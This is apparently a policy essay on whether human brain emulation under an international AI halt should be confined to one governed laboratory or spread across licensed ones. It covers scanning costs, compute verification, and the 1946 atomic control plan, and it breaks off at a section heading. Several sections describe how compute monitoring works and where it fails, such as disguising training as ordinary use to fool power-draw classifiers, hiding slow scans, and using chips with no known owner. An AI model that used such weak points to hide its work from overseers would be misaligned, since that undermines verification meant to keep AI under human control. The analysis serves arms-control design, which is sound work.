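# One International Laboratory or Many Licensed Ones for Human Brain Emulation

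## Human brain emulation under a halt on AI, and two ways to organise it

Human brain emulation is a proposed technique for scanning a person's brain in fine detail and running the result as software. The software, called a human emulation, would reproduce the workings of that brain closely enough to behave as the person would. Nobody has made one. Emulation comes up in AI policy because some people who want a halt, meaning an international agreement to stop developing advanced AI that is not copied from a brain, would let work on emulation continue. No halt is in force. If states agreed to one that allowed emulation, they would have to decide whether to restrict the work to one laboratory that they govern together or allow several licensed laboratories to do it.

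### What an emulation is and how researchers would make one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would draw on the stored memory itself, or report that there was none. A treaty that exempts emulation would have to define it by this difference. Otherwise a developer could train an ordinary AI model on one person's letters and recordings and call it an emulation.

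Brain emulation has three steps. In the first, researchers record activity in a living brain, with electrodes or by filming neurons that carry a fluorescent marker. The recordings show how cells fire and respond, and researchers also use them to test the finished model.

The next step, mapping the wiring, happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

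Modellers then give each mapped neuron a set of equations, adjust the equations until the network's activity resembles the recordings, and connect the network to a simulated body so it can sense and act.

All three steps are less advanced for larger brains. In the table below, the recorded shares come from *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), a plain-language companion to the survey. The state of the fly's wiring comes from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), and the remaining entries come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

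| | Neurons | Share recorded, cell by cell | Wiring mapped | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Basic crawling in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | about 1% | Whole brain and nerve cord, male and female | Whole-brain models that reproduce some feeding and grooming circuits |
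| Mouse | about 70 million | about 2% | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

Most of the recent news has come from the fruit fly. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain, who work on brain mapping at Google, announced the complete map of a male fly's central nervous system. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest finished map by number of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Philip Shiu and co-workers had already built a working model from an earlier map of a female brain in 2024. They gave some 127,000 neurons the same simple equations, took the strength of each connection from the map, and tuned a single number for the whole brain. The model was right in 91% of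 164 predictions about feeding and grooming.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fly's brain driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form a memory because its connections cannot change with experience.

Members of the public have since posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The best-known one had been trained so heavily on a single music track that it could not play others. In his view, nobody has uploaded a fly. He points out that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long its signal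 takes or how the receiving cell will react.

These omissions matter more for a human than for a fly. Much of a fly's behaviour follows from wiring that is nearly the same in every fly, whereas a person's memories and habits come from a lifetime of changes to the connections. A human emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then lose track of what it was doing. To make it remember things over days, modellers would need the rules by which connections change. These are hard to observe because the only methods that resolve single connections across a volume of tissue destroy the tissue. Slightly wrong rules might produce something like a person on long-term medication, recognisable but altered in mood and judgement.

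It is also unclear which molecules a scan has to capture. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about the computer scientist David Dalrymple's plan to upload a human before 2040, one participant estimated a roughly 70% chance that proteins in the membranes of neurons would be an obstacle. Electron microscopes show the shape of a membrane but very little of its chemistry.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible, so a human emulation would have to infer how cells behave from their structure, using rules learned in animals. The largest human-scale simulation so far used 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors and ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Its builders estimated the wiring from medical scans instead of tracing it, so it did not reproduce any particular person's brain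 at the level of neurons. Januszewski and Jain still describe modelling the human brain as out of reach. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey's findings, treats faithful models of insects and small fish as possible within the decade and places the start of a human project "in about a decade or more".

### Why a halt might leave room for emulation

The best-known reason for combining a halt on AI with work on brain emulation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, believe that people at their present level of ability should not be trying to solve alignment, the problem of making advanced AI act as its makers intend. They want humanity to first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the more capable people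 who result. In their view, the purpose of a halt is to allow time for this.

Others turned to emulation for different reasons. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, held partly because many of them had come to expect advanced AI sooner. The hope was that software copied from a human brain would have human values from the start, without being trained to. The 2023 dialogue on Dalrymple's plan presents uploading alignment researchers, so that they can run faster, as a third option alongside slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive.

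One of the three main objections is that the neuroscience behind emulation could speed up ordinary AI development without making it safer. The Foresight participants discussed this danger and reported no consensus on it. A halt would weaken the objection but not remove it, because published findings about how brains learn would still be available when the halt ended.

A second objection is that an emulation may itself be dangerous. A person who can be copied, sped up and made more intelligent would have more power than any human has had, and good character would do little to prevent serious mistakes. Supporters answer that many people with differing values could be uploaded and enhanced slowly, so that none got far ahead of the rest. This would require someone to control who is scanned and what happens to the copies.

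The last objection is that emulation would make little difference. Sceptics writing in 2026 argue that without a halt, AI able to do most intellectual work will arrive well before the first human emulation and do that work far more cheaply. Emulation could therefore matter only under a halt, and probably not much even then. They estimate that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100-class AI chips, costing about $40,000 an hour, and would run at between one and five times human speed. An hour of its thinking would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a skilled living person. They see about a 1% chance that states will maintain a halt together and that emulations will also be useful enough to reduce the danger.

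Cost remains a strong objection to emulation under a halt. A halt removes AI, the cheaper alternative, but living experts are still available, so an emulation would have to offer something that hiring more people does not, such as exact copies of one trusted person or a mind that others can enhance. The 1% figure is less relevant here because it partly reflects the chance that states agree on a halt at all, and a government deciding how to organise emulation during a halt would already know that they had agreed.

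The sceptics estimate that the first human emulation would come a year or somewhat more after very capable AI arrives, assuming that such AI does most of the research. Without that help, under a halt, the work would probably take decades, and whatever body states set up to do it would have to stay honest and well guarded throughout. That body would eventually need computing clusters of the kind that a halt is meant to restrict.

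### One laboratory or several

In the single-laboratory design, one internationally governed body does all human emulation work at one site, and the work is illegal for everyone else. In the licensed-laboratories design, several separate bodies may do the work under common rules and inspection. They might belong to governments, universities or companies, and they might compete.

Neuroscientists have given reasons for concentrating the work, though not with a halt in mind. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that even a complete mouse connectome will need a central, large-scale facility instead of scattered academic laboratories, and they picture a human scan as an operation at least as large as a semiconductor factory. For the human brain, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists a coalition of governments, philanthropists and industry on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European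 particle physics laboratory near Geneva. These arguments concern the size of the equipment and give no reason to forbid a second facility. Zanichelli and colleagues also see a drawback to a central facility, which is that fewer groups might be able to contribute. Before such a facility is built, they recommend using specialised startups and focused research organisations (independent teams funded to pursue one engineering goal) alongside academic laboratories.

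Talk of "one project" tends to run together four choices that states could make separately:

- **One owner:** a single body holds the equipment, employs the staff and decides what they do.
- **One site:** the work happens in one place, and so on the territory of one host state, or of two if the site straddles a border.
- **Exclusivity:** the law forbids the activity to anyone but the authorised body.
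- **Secrecy:** the body keeps its methods and results from outsiders.

CERN has one owner, an organisation of member states, and one main site. It publishes its science and has no exclusivity, since other countries run their own accelerators. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, also had one owner, but it worked in strict secrecy across many sites and had no way to forbid Germany or the Soviet Union from doing the same work. In brain mapping, an existing collaboration called SYNAPSE is one programme with several owners and many sites. It uses about ten synchrotrons, which are large X-ray sources, and aims to image a whole human brain at a resolution too coarse to show individual connections.

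The single-laboratory option combines one owner, one site and exclusivity. It does not specify how secret the work should be, which will be awkward to settle because inspectors and member states need to see what the laboratory is doing, but thieves must not.

The argument about cheating depends mostly on exclusivity. Licensing keeps a weaker form of exclusivity, since emulation without a licence would still be a crime, but it makes a secret project easier to hide. In a country with a licensed laboratory, an order for two hundred microscopes or the hiring of a team that traces human neurons has an innocent explanation. Where nobody in the country may do the work, innocent explanations are harder to find, although a laboratory that maps mouse brains would buy many of the same instruments.

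### What inspectors and guards would be trying to prevent

Inspectors check declarations for correctness and completeness, and a regime can do well at one and badly at the other. A declaration is correct if the information in it is true. If a laboratory declares that it ran ten emulations in March and its computer logs record eleven, its declaration is incorrect. Declarations are complete if no site or activity has been left out. If a company is secretly scanning a human brain in an undeclared warehouse abroad, the declarations are incomplete, even if every declared laboratory has reported accurately.

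The other two dangers, leaks and capture, can arise inside a laboratory whose declarations are all in order. A leak is the spread of protected data or methods to someone not authorised to have them. For example, an engineer might copy an emulation file, the processed data needed to run an emulation, and sell it to a firm that runs the person without consent. That engineer would be an insider, someone with authorised access who steals, sabotages or leaks. Capture happens when one state, faction or group takes control of a laboratory and uses it for its own ends. For example, the host state's army might surround the building during a crisis and order the staff to put every emulation to work for its ministry of defence.

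The argument for a single laboratory is that it makes cheating easier to detect, by enough to outweigh its disadvantages. These include slower work, fewer scientific approaches and keeping everything worth stealing or seizing in one place. The argument fails if inspectors could police a handful of licensed laboratories nearly as well, or if concentrating the work raises the danger of a leak or capture by more than it lowers the danger of a hidden project.

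## What inspectors would have to check at one laboratory and at many

How well inspectors could police either design depends on how easy the work is to detect. Scanning a human brain within a year would take a facility the size of a factory, which is hard to hide. But the finished emulation would run in a data centre that inspectors would find hard to tell apart from several hundred others.

The most detailed figures for both come from the sceptics who costed emulation in 2026. The figures are rough, because the sceptics worked them out partly with an AI model and assumed microscopes that nobody has built. Readers can check most of the figures against the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

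### Preparing and scanning the brain

Preserving a brain leaves little visible evidence. A preserved brain takes up less than a litre and a half, and hospitals and brain banks already keep many of them. Inspectors at a declared laboratory could count the brains and match each to a consent form, but satellites and customs officers would not notice an additional one.

Preparing the brain for the microscope takes far more labour. In the cheapest method, expansion microscopy, technicians embed tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until light microscopes can show single connections. The sceptics assume the brain is cut into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block spends four or five days in chemical baths and needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling. To finish in a year, a laboratory would need 1,000 to 2,000 people at the bench.

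The 6,500 blocks of gel in process at any moment would fill about 27 litres, so an inspector would do better to look for staff and machines than for tanks of tissue. The sceptics allow for 25 to 30 cubic metres, which is more than the 18 cubic metres that Schons gives for an entire brain after 24-fold expansion. They mistakenly took a one-millimetre cube that swells sixteenfold to be 16 centimetres wide instead of 1.6.

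The number of microscopes depends on how fast each one works.

| Method | Tissue imaged per microscope per year | Microscopes for a one-year human scan |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, with a standard light microscope | 1.3 mm³ | about 900,000 |
| Electron microscopes with many beams | 6 mm³ | about 190,000 |
| Expansion, with faster optics not yet built | 75 mm³ | about 16,000 |

The sceptics prefer the last method and estimate its cost at about $4 billion. This assumes a light microscope that scans tissue about twelve times as fast as the best electron microscopes, but Zanichelli and colleagues say only that such instruments could become competitive with electron microscopes. If they were only as fast, the scan would need closer to 190,000 of them. For electron microscopes, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 running for ten years, somewhat more than the table gives.

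Even 16,000 microscopes would be hard to buy without being noticed. According to the sceptics, manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, so the order would equal decades of world output. But a government could build its own, since each is a fairly simple assembly of a laser, lenses, a camera and a moving stage. Inspectors would therefore have to watch sales of lasers and cameras too.

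A cheat who spread the same scan over ten years would need only 1,600 microscopes and 100 to 200 bench staff, and half as many over twenty years. That would fit in an ordinary industrial building. A treaty would therefore have to limit how much tissue a site can image over many years, and inspectors would have to add up purchases over the same period.

X-ray imaging would be easier to monitor, because synchrotrons are in known places and have long queues of users. The SYNAPSE collaboration plans to image 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, fast enough to scan a human brain in about ten weeks, but only at a coarse resolution. One proposal for showing single connections is to expand the tissue first. Expanding it 24-fold in each dimension would multiply its volume almost 14,000 times, so a scan at the same speed would take more than two thousand years.

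Once inside a suspicious building, inspectors could quickly find out whether brain tissue was human by running a genetic test on one block. Human tissue alone would not prove a violation, since researchers already map small pieces of human brain removed during surgery. Inspectors would also have to establish how much of the brain was there.

### Tracing the images and building the model

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits of data a second, or about 5 terabits with strong compression. They expect a data centre beside the microscopes to process it. The sceptics allow ten exabytes (ten million terabytes) for the compressed images, which would require $100 million to $500 million of storage hardware. An inspector could look for a data centre of this kind next to a laboratory. A ten-year scan would again be harder to spot, because its compressed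 data, at half a terabit a second, could be sent over a commercial fibre line to a data centre elsewhere.

Tracing the neurons could need more computing than anything else in the project. Schons reports that 1,000 graphics processors would now take one to two years to process a scan of a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate, processing a scan of one in a year would take 2.4 to 4.8 million processors. That is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a count used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements. The sceptics expect better algorithms to make tracing a minor cost, but until then it would be very hard to hide.

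Inspectors will not be able to look for a large workforce of human proofreaders, although one would be even harder to hide, because software will have to do nearly all the correcting before anyone can finish a human connectome. Experts correcting the best-known map of human tissue spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron, and at that pace a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. A tracing system from 2025 made such work 84 times faster, but a whole brain would still occupy about two million people for a year.

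Inspectors would have the least evidence to check for model building. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate the computing it needs, because that depends on the model and the data. Much of the laboratory work would be growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. The sceptics estimate that a million such measurements would take about 60 microscopes and $100 million, and that a hundred million measurements would take 6,000 microscopes and $5 billion to $10 billion. From outside, the building would resemble a drug company's screening laboratory. The rules derived from these measurements would probably apply to most people with some adjustment, so lawful research, once published, could also help a secret project.

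The best lead for inspectors at this step may be the researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would monitor where researchers work. Such monitoring is easier in brain emulation while the field is this small.

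### Running the emulation

The sceptics' figure of 20,000 H100-class chips for one emulation is the central estimate in a range from 10,000 to 40,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a moderately detailed model to need a cluster close in capability to xAI's original Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. The sceptics' range is lower because they update a connection only when a signal arrives and, in their central case, leave out the weakest connections. Neither shortcut has been proven on a faithful model of a brain.

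Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 of these chips with about 10 megawatts. The following figures use that ratio and treat every frontier chip as equal to an H100.

| Estimate for one emulation | Chips | Power | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, low | 10,000 | 10 MW | 0.05% |
| Sceptics, central | 20,000 | 20 MW | 0.1% |
| Sceptics, high | 40,000 | 40 MW | 0.2% |
| Cluster the size of Colossus | 100,000 | 100 MW | 0.5% |

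Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By most of these estimates, an emulation would therefore run in a data centre large enough to be found, but that data centre might be hard to identify among the others. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), warn that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

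Running in real time does confine an emulation to one area. In the sceptics' design, every chip finishes a step and exchanges results with the others each tenth of a millisecond. Light in a glass fibre travels about 20 kilometres in that time, so a cheat could not spread a real-time emulation over distant cities. At a hundredth of human speed, the limit would be about 2,000 kilometres. A slow emulation might also keep part of its data in cheaper memory and so use fewer AI chips. It would be of little use for urgent work, but inspectors could not assume that every cheat needed speed.

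The chip count could also fall. By one estimate, matching the brain's useful work would take about a thousandth of the computing needed to simulate its biology. If someone could simplify an emulation that far, it might run on a few racks and no longer be detectable by satellite. No one knows whether the simplified emulation would still behave as the same person over months or years.

### What chip and data-centre monitoring can do now

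Most work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres that a government has declared. The methods in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) start with inspectors visiting the building, counting the chips and installing cameras, all of which is possible with current technology. Chips could also report their location by timing signals to several servers, but today's security would not stop a capable state from extracting a chip's secret key and faking the answer.

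Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five seconds of power draw, their classifier separated training, ordinary use of a finished model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, on models not in its training data.

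They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise with a detector trained on the others, which caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which scatters small updates among ordinary use, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that flags the brief dip in power during an update raised that to at least 98%. These results are strong, but they come from one chip, and the method requires an inspector's probe on the hardware.

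Nobody has tried this on a brain emulation. The classifier might well label one as non-AI computing, because simulating neurons involves scattered, irregular calculations unlike those of a language model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and inspectors looking for emulations could have the same trouble. But an emulation might have its own power signature. If thousands of chips advance the simulation together every tenth of a millisecond, their power draw could pulse 10,000 times a second, well within what Gargiulo and Kulp's probe can record. Someone would have to measure this before inspectors relied on it, and an operator might blur the pulse by changing the simulation's time step or speed.

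MIRI also suggests logging what the chips do and repeating a sample of the work on trusted hardware. With an emulation, repeating an hour of work could mean putting a person through that hour again, and the logs would record someone's thoughts. Unlike an ordinary data centre, an emulation laboratory would need rules for both the repeated runs and the logs.

A less intrusive check is to monitor the data cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a timed digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later ask, the operator must show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. At an emulation laboratory, the same record could help reveal that a file had been stolen. The paper leaves undeclared sites out of scope.

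These tools are at the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own trial of network taps and repeated computation on one rack of H200s. It also describes a test bed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes what it finds. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, together with one data centre that all parties have verified. According to the report, rules on data-centre AI could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

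Undeclared computing remains the weak point of inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that when a small amount of computing is enough for a violation, tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones is still workable, but finding hidden ones is not. The research group Epoch AI has located data centres holding 15% of the world's frontier chips and traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. On the sceptics' central estimate, 200,000 of them could run ten emulations.

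A halt would require governments to control AI chips anyway. Under the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, governments would gather these chips into monitored facilities and switch off those whose use inspectors could not verify. If that worked, a secret emulation would have few places to run, however many emulation laboratories the treaty allowed. Failure would put the halt itself at risk. The choice between one laboratory and several therefore matters more for policing scans than for policing computers.

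### How far a single laboratory helps

With one laboratory, inspectors have fewer declared sites to verify. They need one resident team and one set of records instead of, say, five of each. But if the total amount of emulation work stays the same, they still have just as many brains, microscopes and chips to account for, which limits the saving.

A single site also avoids the need for transfers between laboratories. With five licensed laboratories, preserved brains, tissue, disk drives and staff might move between any of ten pairs, and something could go missing from each shipment between one inventory and the next. A licence could reduce this risk by requiring each laboratory to do every step itself. However, a single laboratory might need more than one site. A hundred emulations would need about two million chips and two gigawatts of power on the central estimate, and if the local grid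 could not supply that, some would have to run elsewhere.

If only one laboratory may carry out human-scale scans, inspectors can treat any such scan elsewhere as a violation on sight. A 1946 plan for atomic energy claimed the same benefit for international ownership over inspection. Licensing many laboratories works almost as well when inspectors find an unlicensed scan, since they only need to check the address against a short register. A single laboratory helps more when the evidence is incomplete, because no government can then explain a suspicious purchase by pointing to a licensed laboratory of its own.

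Inspectors would have to search for secret sites under either design, and many of the places they found would be doing lawful animal research with the same equipment. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for scanning a whole one by 2033. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the best electron microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in about four years. An inspector would expect to see a row of such machines at the start of a human scan too.

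### A hundred flagged sites

Suppose, for illustration, that purchase records, satellite images and power data flag 100 installations under a system of five licensed laboratories. Five are the licensed laboratories, 80 are lawful animal laboratories, 14 are chip plants and other businesses with many microscopes, and one is secretly scanning a human brain. Suppose that inspectors can make 15 surprise visits a year, choose sites at random and always recognise a secret scan.

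The table compares this with a single laboratory, then shows both designs with all large-scale animal mapping moved to four declared sites under permanent inspection.

| | Five licensed | One laboratory | Five licensed, animal work concentrated | One laboratory, animal work concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites flagged | 100 | 96 | 24 | 20 |
| Under permanent inspection | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Left to investigate | 95 | 95 | 15 | 15 |
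| Chance of finding the secret site in a year | 16% | 16% | 100% | 100% |

Moving from five laboratories to one removes four sites that inspectors already knew about, but it doesn't reduce the number of other sites they have to search. Concentrating the animal work cuts that number from 95 to 15, whether there is one laboratory or five.

The example is unfair to the single laboratory because it treats all unexplained sites alike. Under licensing, a secret site could pose as a supplier or training centre for a licensed laboratory, and the search would take longer if inspectors needed several visits to check such stories. A single laboratory would probably have fewer suppliers, and it could confirm them all itself. The example also overstates how well inspection would work under any design, because it assumes that monitoring flags the secret site. Monitoring might never flag a slow scan that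 used a few hundred microscopes.

The number of visits would be a political question, because states that refused to open 95 laboratories to surprise inspection might agree to open 15. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests and settled for a treaty that left out underground explosions, which needed intrusive inspection. Seismographs of the time could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Remote monitoring would similarly be unable to distinguish a secret human scan from a lawful animal one.

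Confining the work to one laboratory would hinder science, since Schons counts a few thousand laboratories that produce data on neural tissue. A treaty could spare most of them by restricting only sites that can image more than a set amount of tissue. A laboratory with twenty of the fast microscopes that the sceptics assume would still need 800 years to scan a human brain. Monkey research would be harder to exempt. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a human brain would produce about ten to thirteen times as much image data as a macaque's, so a laboratory able to map one macaque brain a year could map a person's in little more than a decade. Researchers would probably want to test their methods on monkeys before scanning a person, and inspectors would most need to watch the laboratories built for those tests.

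## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under one international owner

The fullest argument that a single owner makes cheating easier to detect dates from March 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. That month, the US State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants who had spent seven weeks studying how to control the weapon. The report proposed that an international body own and run every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired them. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three consultants were company executives. The plan never took effect.

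### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system for a world in which countries promised not to make bombs but kept their own mines and reactors. This was hard because a reactor that produces plutonium for electricity can also supply a weapons programme, and the two kinds of work look the same for most of the process from ore to finished material. At every stage, inspectors would have to find out what the operators intended, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant, which raises the share of the isotope used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors to check people as well as meters.

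The consultants gave even more weight to the human and political problems. They doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith. Large numbers of foreigners questioning workers of every rank would cause friction, in America as much as anywhere. Above all, countries that ran their own dangerous plants would remain rivals, and each would have a reason to start a secret programme because it suspected the others.

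Inspectors of licensed emulation laboratories would face the same technical difficulty. Computers that run ten authorised emulations could also run an unauthorised eleventh, and the building would look the same. The argument about rivalry applies to emulation only if governments come to see emulations as a source of national power, as they might if emulated engineers could design weapons.

But the consultants were too pessimistic about what states would tolerate. Many countries now admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to nuclear plants they own.

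### Which stages the authority would own

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from individual countries. They called an activity dangerous if it could solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon itself. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium or control them under lease. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, build small research reactors and eventually run power stations on fuel leased from the authority.

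This division was possible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, its rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, and it had few commercial uses. Thorium was useful only to someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. A reactor that produced far less material than a bomb needs also counted as safe.

Barnard and colleagues also considered and rejected giving the authority a monopoly on all atomic work. They thought it would be hard to live under and would bring back some of the suspicion and deceit they expected from inspection. They wanted strong laboratories outside the authority, partly to keep its own experts from becoming isolated.

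The weakest part of the division was its reliance on denaturing, which means adding something to nuclear fuel that spoils it for bombs but not for reactors. The consultants classed large power stations as safe on the assumption that the authority would denature their fuel. They estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

Doubts about denaturing arose at once. Less than two weeks after the plan came out, Manhattan Project scientists met to assess how much safety it gave, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a Department of State press release from 9 April. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, described the principle as still undemonstrated in practice after 25 years.

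The table below applies the consultants' approach to emulation. For each stage, it shows whether a cheat must repeat the stage for every bomb or every running copy, and whether anyone outside the authority would lawfully be doing something similar.

| Stage | Needed each time | Similar lawful work outside the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mining uranium | Yes | None under the plan |
| Enriching uranium | Yes | None under the plan |
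| Scanning a human brain | No, once per person | Mapping animal brains |
| Modelling how brain cells behave | No, and much of it applies to everyone | Ordinary neuroscience |
| Running an emulation | Yes | Other large-scale computing |

Scanning is the step in brain emulation most like uranium enrichment. A treaty could limit the tissue a site may image, much as the consultants limited the output of a reactor. But a country needs more enriched uranium for each bomb it builds, whereas it could make a hundred copies of an engineer from one scan. Controlling enrichment would limit the size of an arsenal for as long as the controls lasted. Controlling scanning would limit how many different people anyone could emulate, but not how many copies anyone could make of a person whose file had already leaked.

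Every running emulation needs AI chips, just as atomic energy needed uranium. In 1946, uranium had so few other uses that an authority could plausibly own all of it. AI chips have too many other uses for an emulation authority to own them all, so it would have to rely on the halt's own controls.

A treaty on emulation could also repeat the mistake over denaturing. Suppose it classed brain scans as safe if they were too coarse to show single connections, and research groups published thousands of them. If software could later infer the missing connections well enough, the published scans could be used to build emulations. The consultants foresaw that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and they gave the authority the job of regularly re-examining it. An authority that changed its mind about a type of reactor could stop leasing fuel for it, but it could not recall scans that had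 already been published.

### Why an unauthorised mine would be a warning

The consultants' plan would have made any uranium mine not run by the authority a violation, whatever its purpose. They called such a violation a "red light". Under inspection alone, the mine would be lawful and inspectors would have to find out where the ore went. The consultants reasoned that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to show that someone is misusing a lawful one.

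The authority would still have to search. Its geologists would need access to any region newly thought to contain ore. If the authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to grant access. The consultants expected to need no large-scale inspection beyond raw materials, because they thought the route from mine to bomb involved too many difficult projects for any country to hide them all.

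The 1946 plan was too confident that one authority could control all uranium mining. According to Wu, Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised the American negotiators, doubted that one body could manage every source of uranium, and in the following years prospectors found it in places where nobody had expected it. A violator might therefore have opened a mine that the authority's surveys had missed, but it would still have needed an enrichment plant or a reactor, which were harder to hide.

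A government that wanted to make its own emulation from scratch would also have to complete a long series of projects, but the most visible one, the scan, would resemble lawful work on animals. If large-scale animal mapping were moved to a few declared sites, any other such site would be a warning sign. The consultants' own rule would go further. The authority would run that work itself, just as their plan gave it every uranium mine even though they hoped much of the ore would fuel power stations. This would be a heavy burden on neuroscience, since researchers studying the brains of monkeys, or even of mice, might have to apply to an international body for time on its microscopes.

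### Why the inspectors would also do research

The consultants thought a body with only police powers would soon be unable to do its job, because inspectors cannot search for a type of factory they have never heard of. Their example was the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which was enormous and used a great deal of electricity. They wrote that enrichment plants would probably always be like that, but that no law of nature required it. The authority had to be the first to know if someone invented a compact method. For the same reason, it would study atomic explosives, so that no country could discover a new kind of bomb before it did.

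Research would also help with recruitment. The consultants compared a purely policing body to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and contrasted it with the airlines, whose prospects attracted able young people. In their plan, an engineer would visit a licensed reactor mainly to give technical advice, and would notice anything odd while there. The authority could also design its plants to be easy to audit, and could leave a uranium deposit in the ground if the ore would be hard to track.

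Later experience counts against part of this argument. Wu observed in 1972 that the IAEA's inspectors specialized in accounting for nuclear material and concentrated more on the processing and use of fuel than on mines. That arrangement suits a technology whose basic methods change slowly.

Emulation is less settled than atomic energy was, so the case for inspectors who do research is stronger. If someone found a way to run emulations on far fewer chips, only people working on the same problem would be likely to anticipate it.

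An authority that studied how to simplify emulations, to learn what cheats could do, might itself invent the method that made cheating easy. The consultants ran a similar risk when they gave their authority the research on explosives, but a new bomb design was of little use to anyone without plutonium or enriched uranium. A method for running emulations on fewer chips would help anyone who had an emulation file.

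The consultants thought it unwise to exclude outside experts from the dangerous work, or from knowledge of it. Brain emulation is such a small field that a single laboratory might hire most of the people in it, leaving few outsiders who could judge whether it was doing its job properly.

### One owner with plants in many countries

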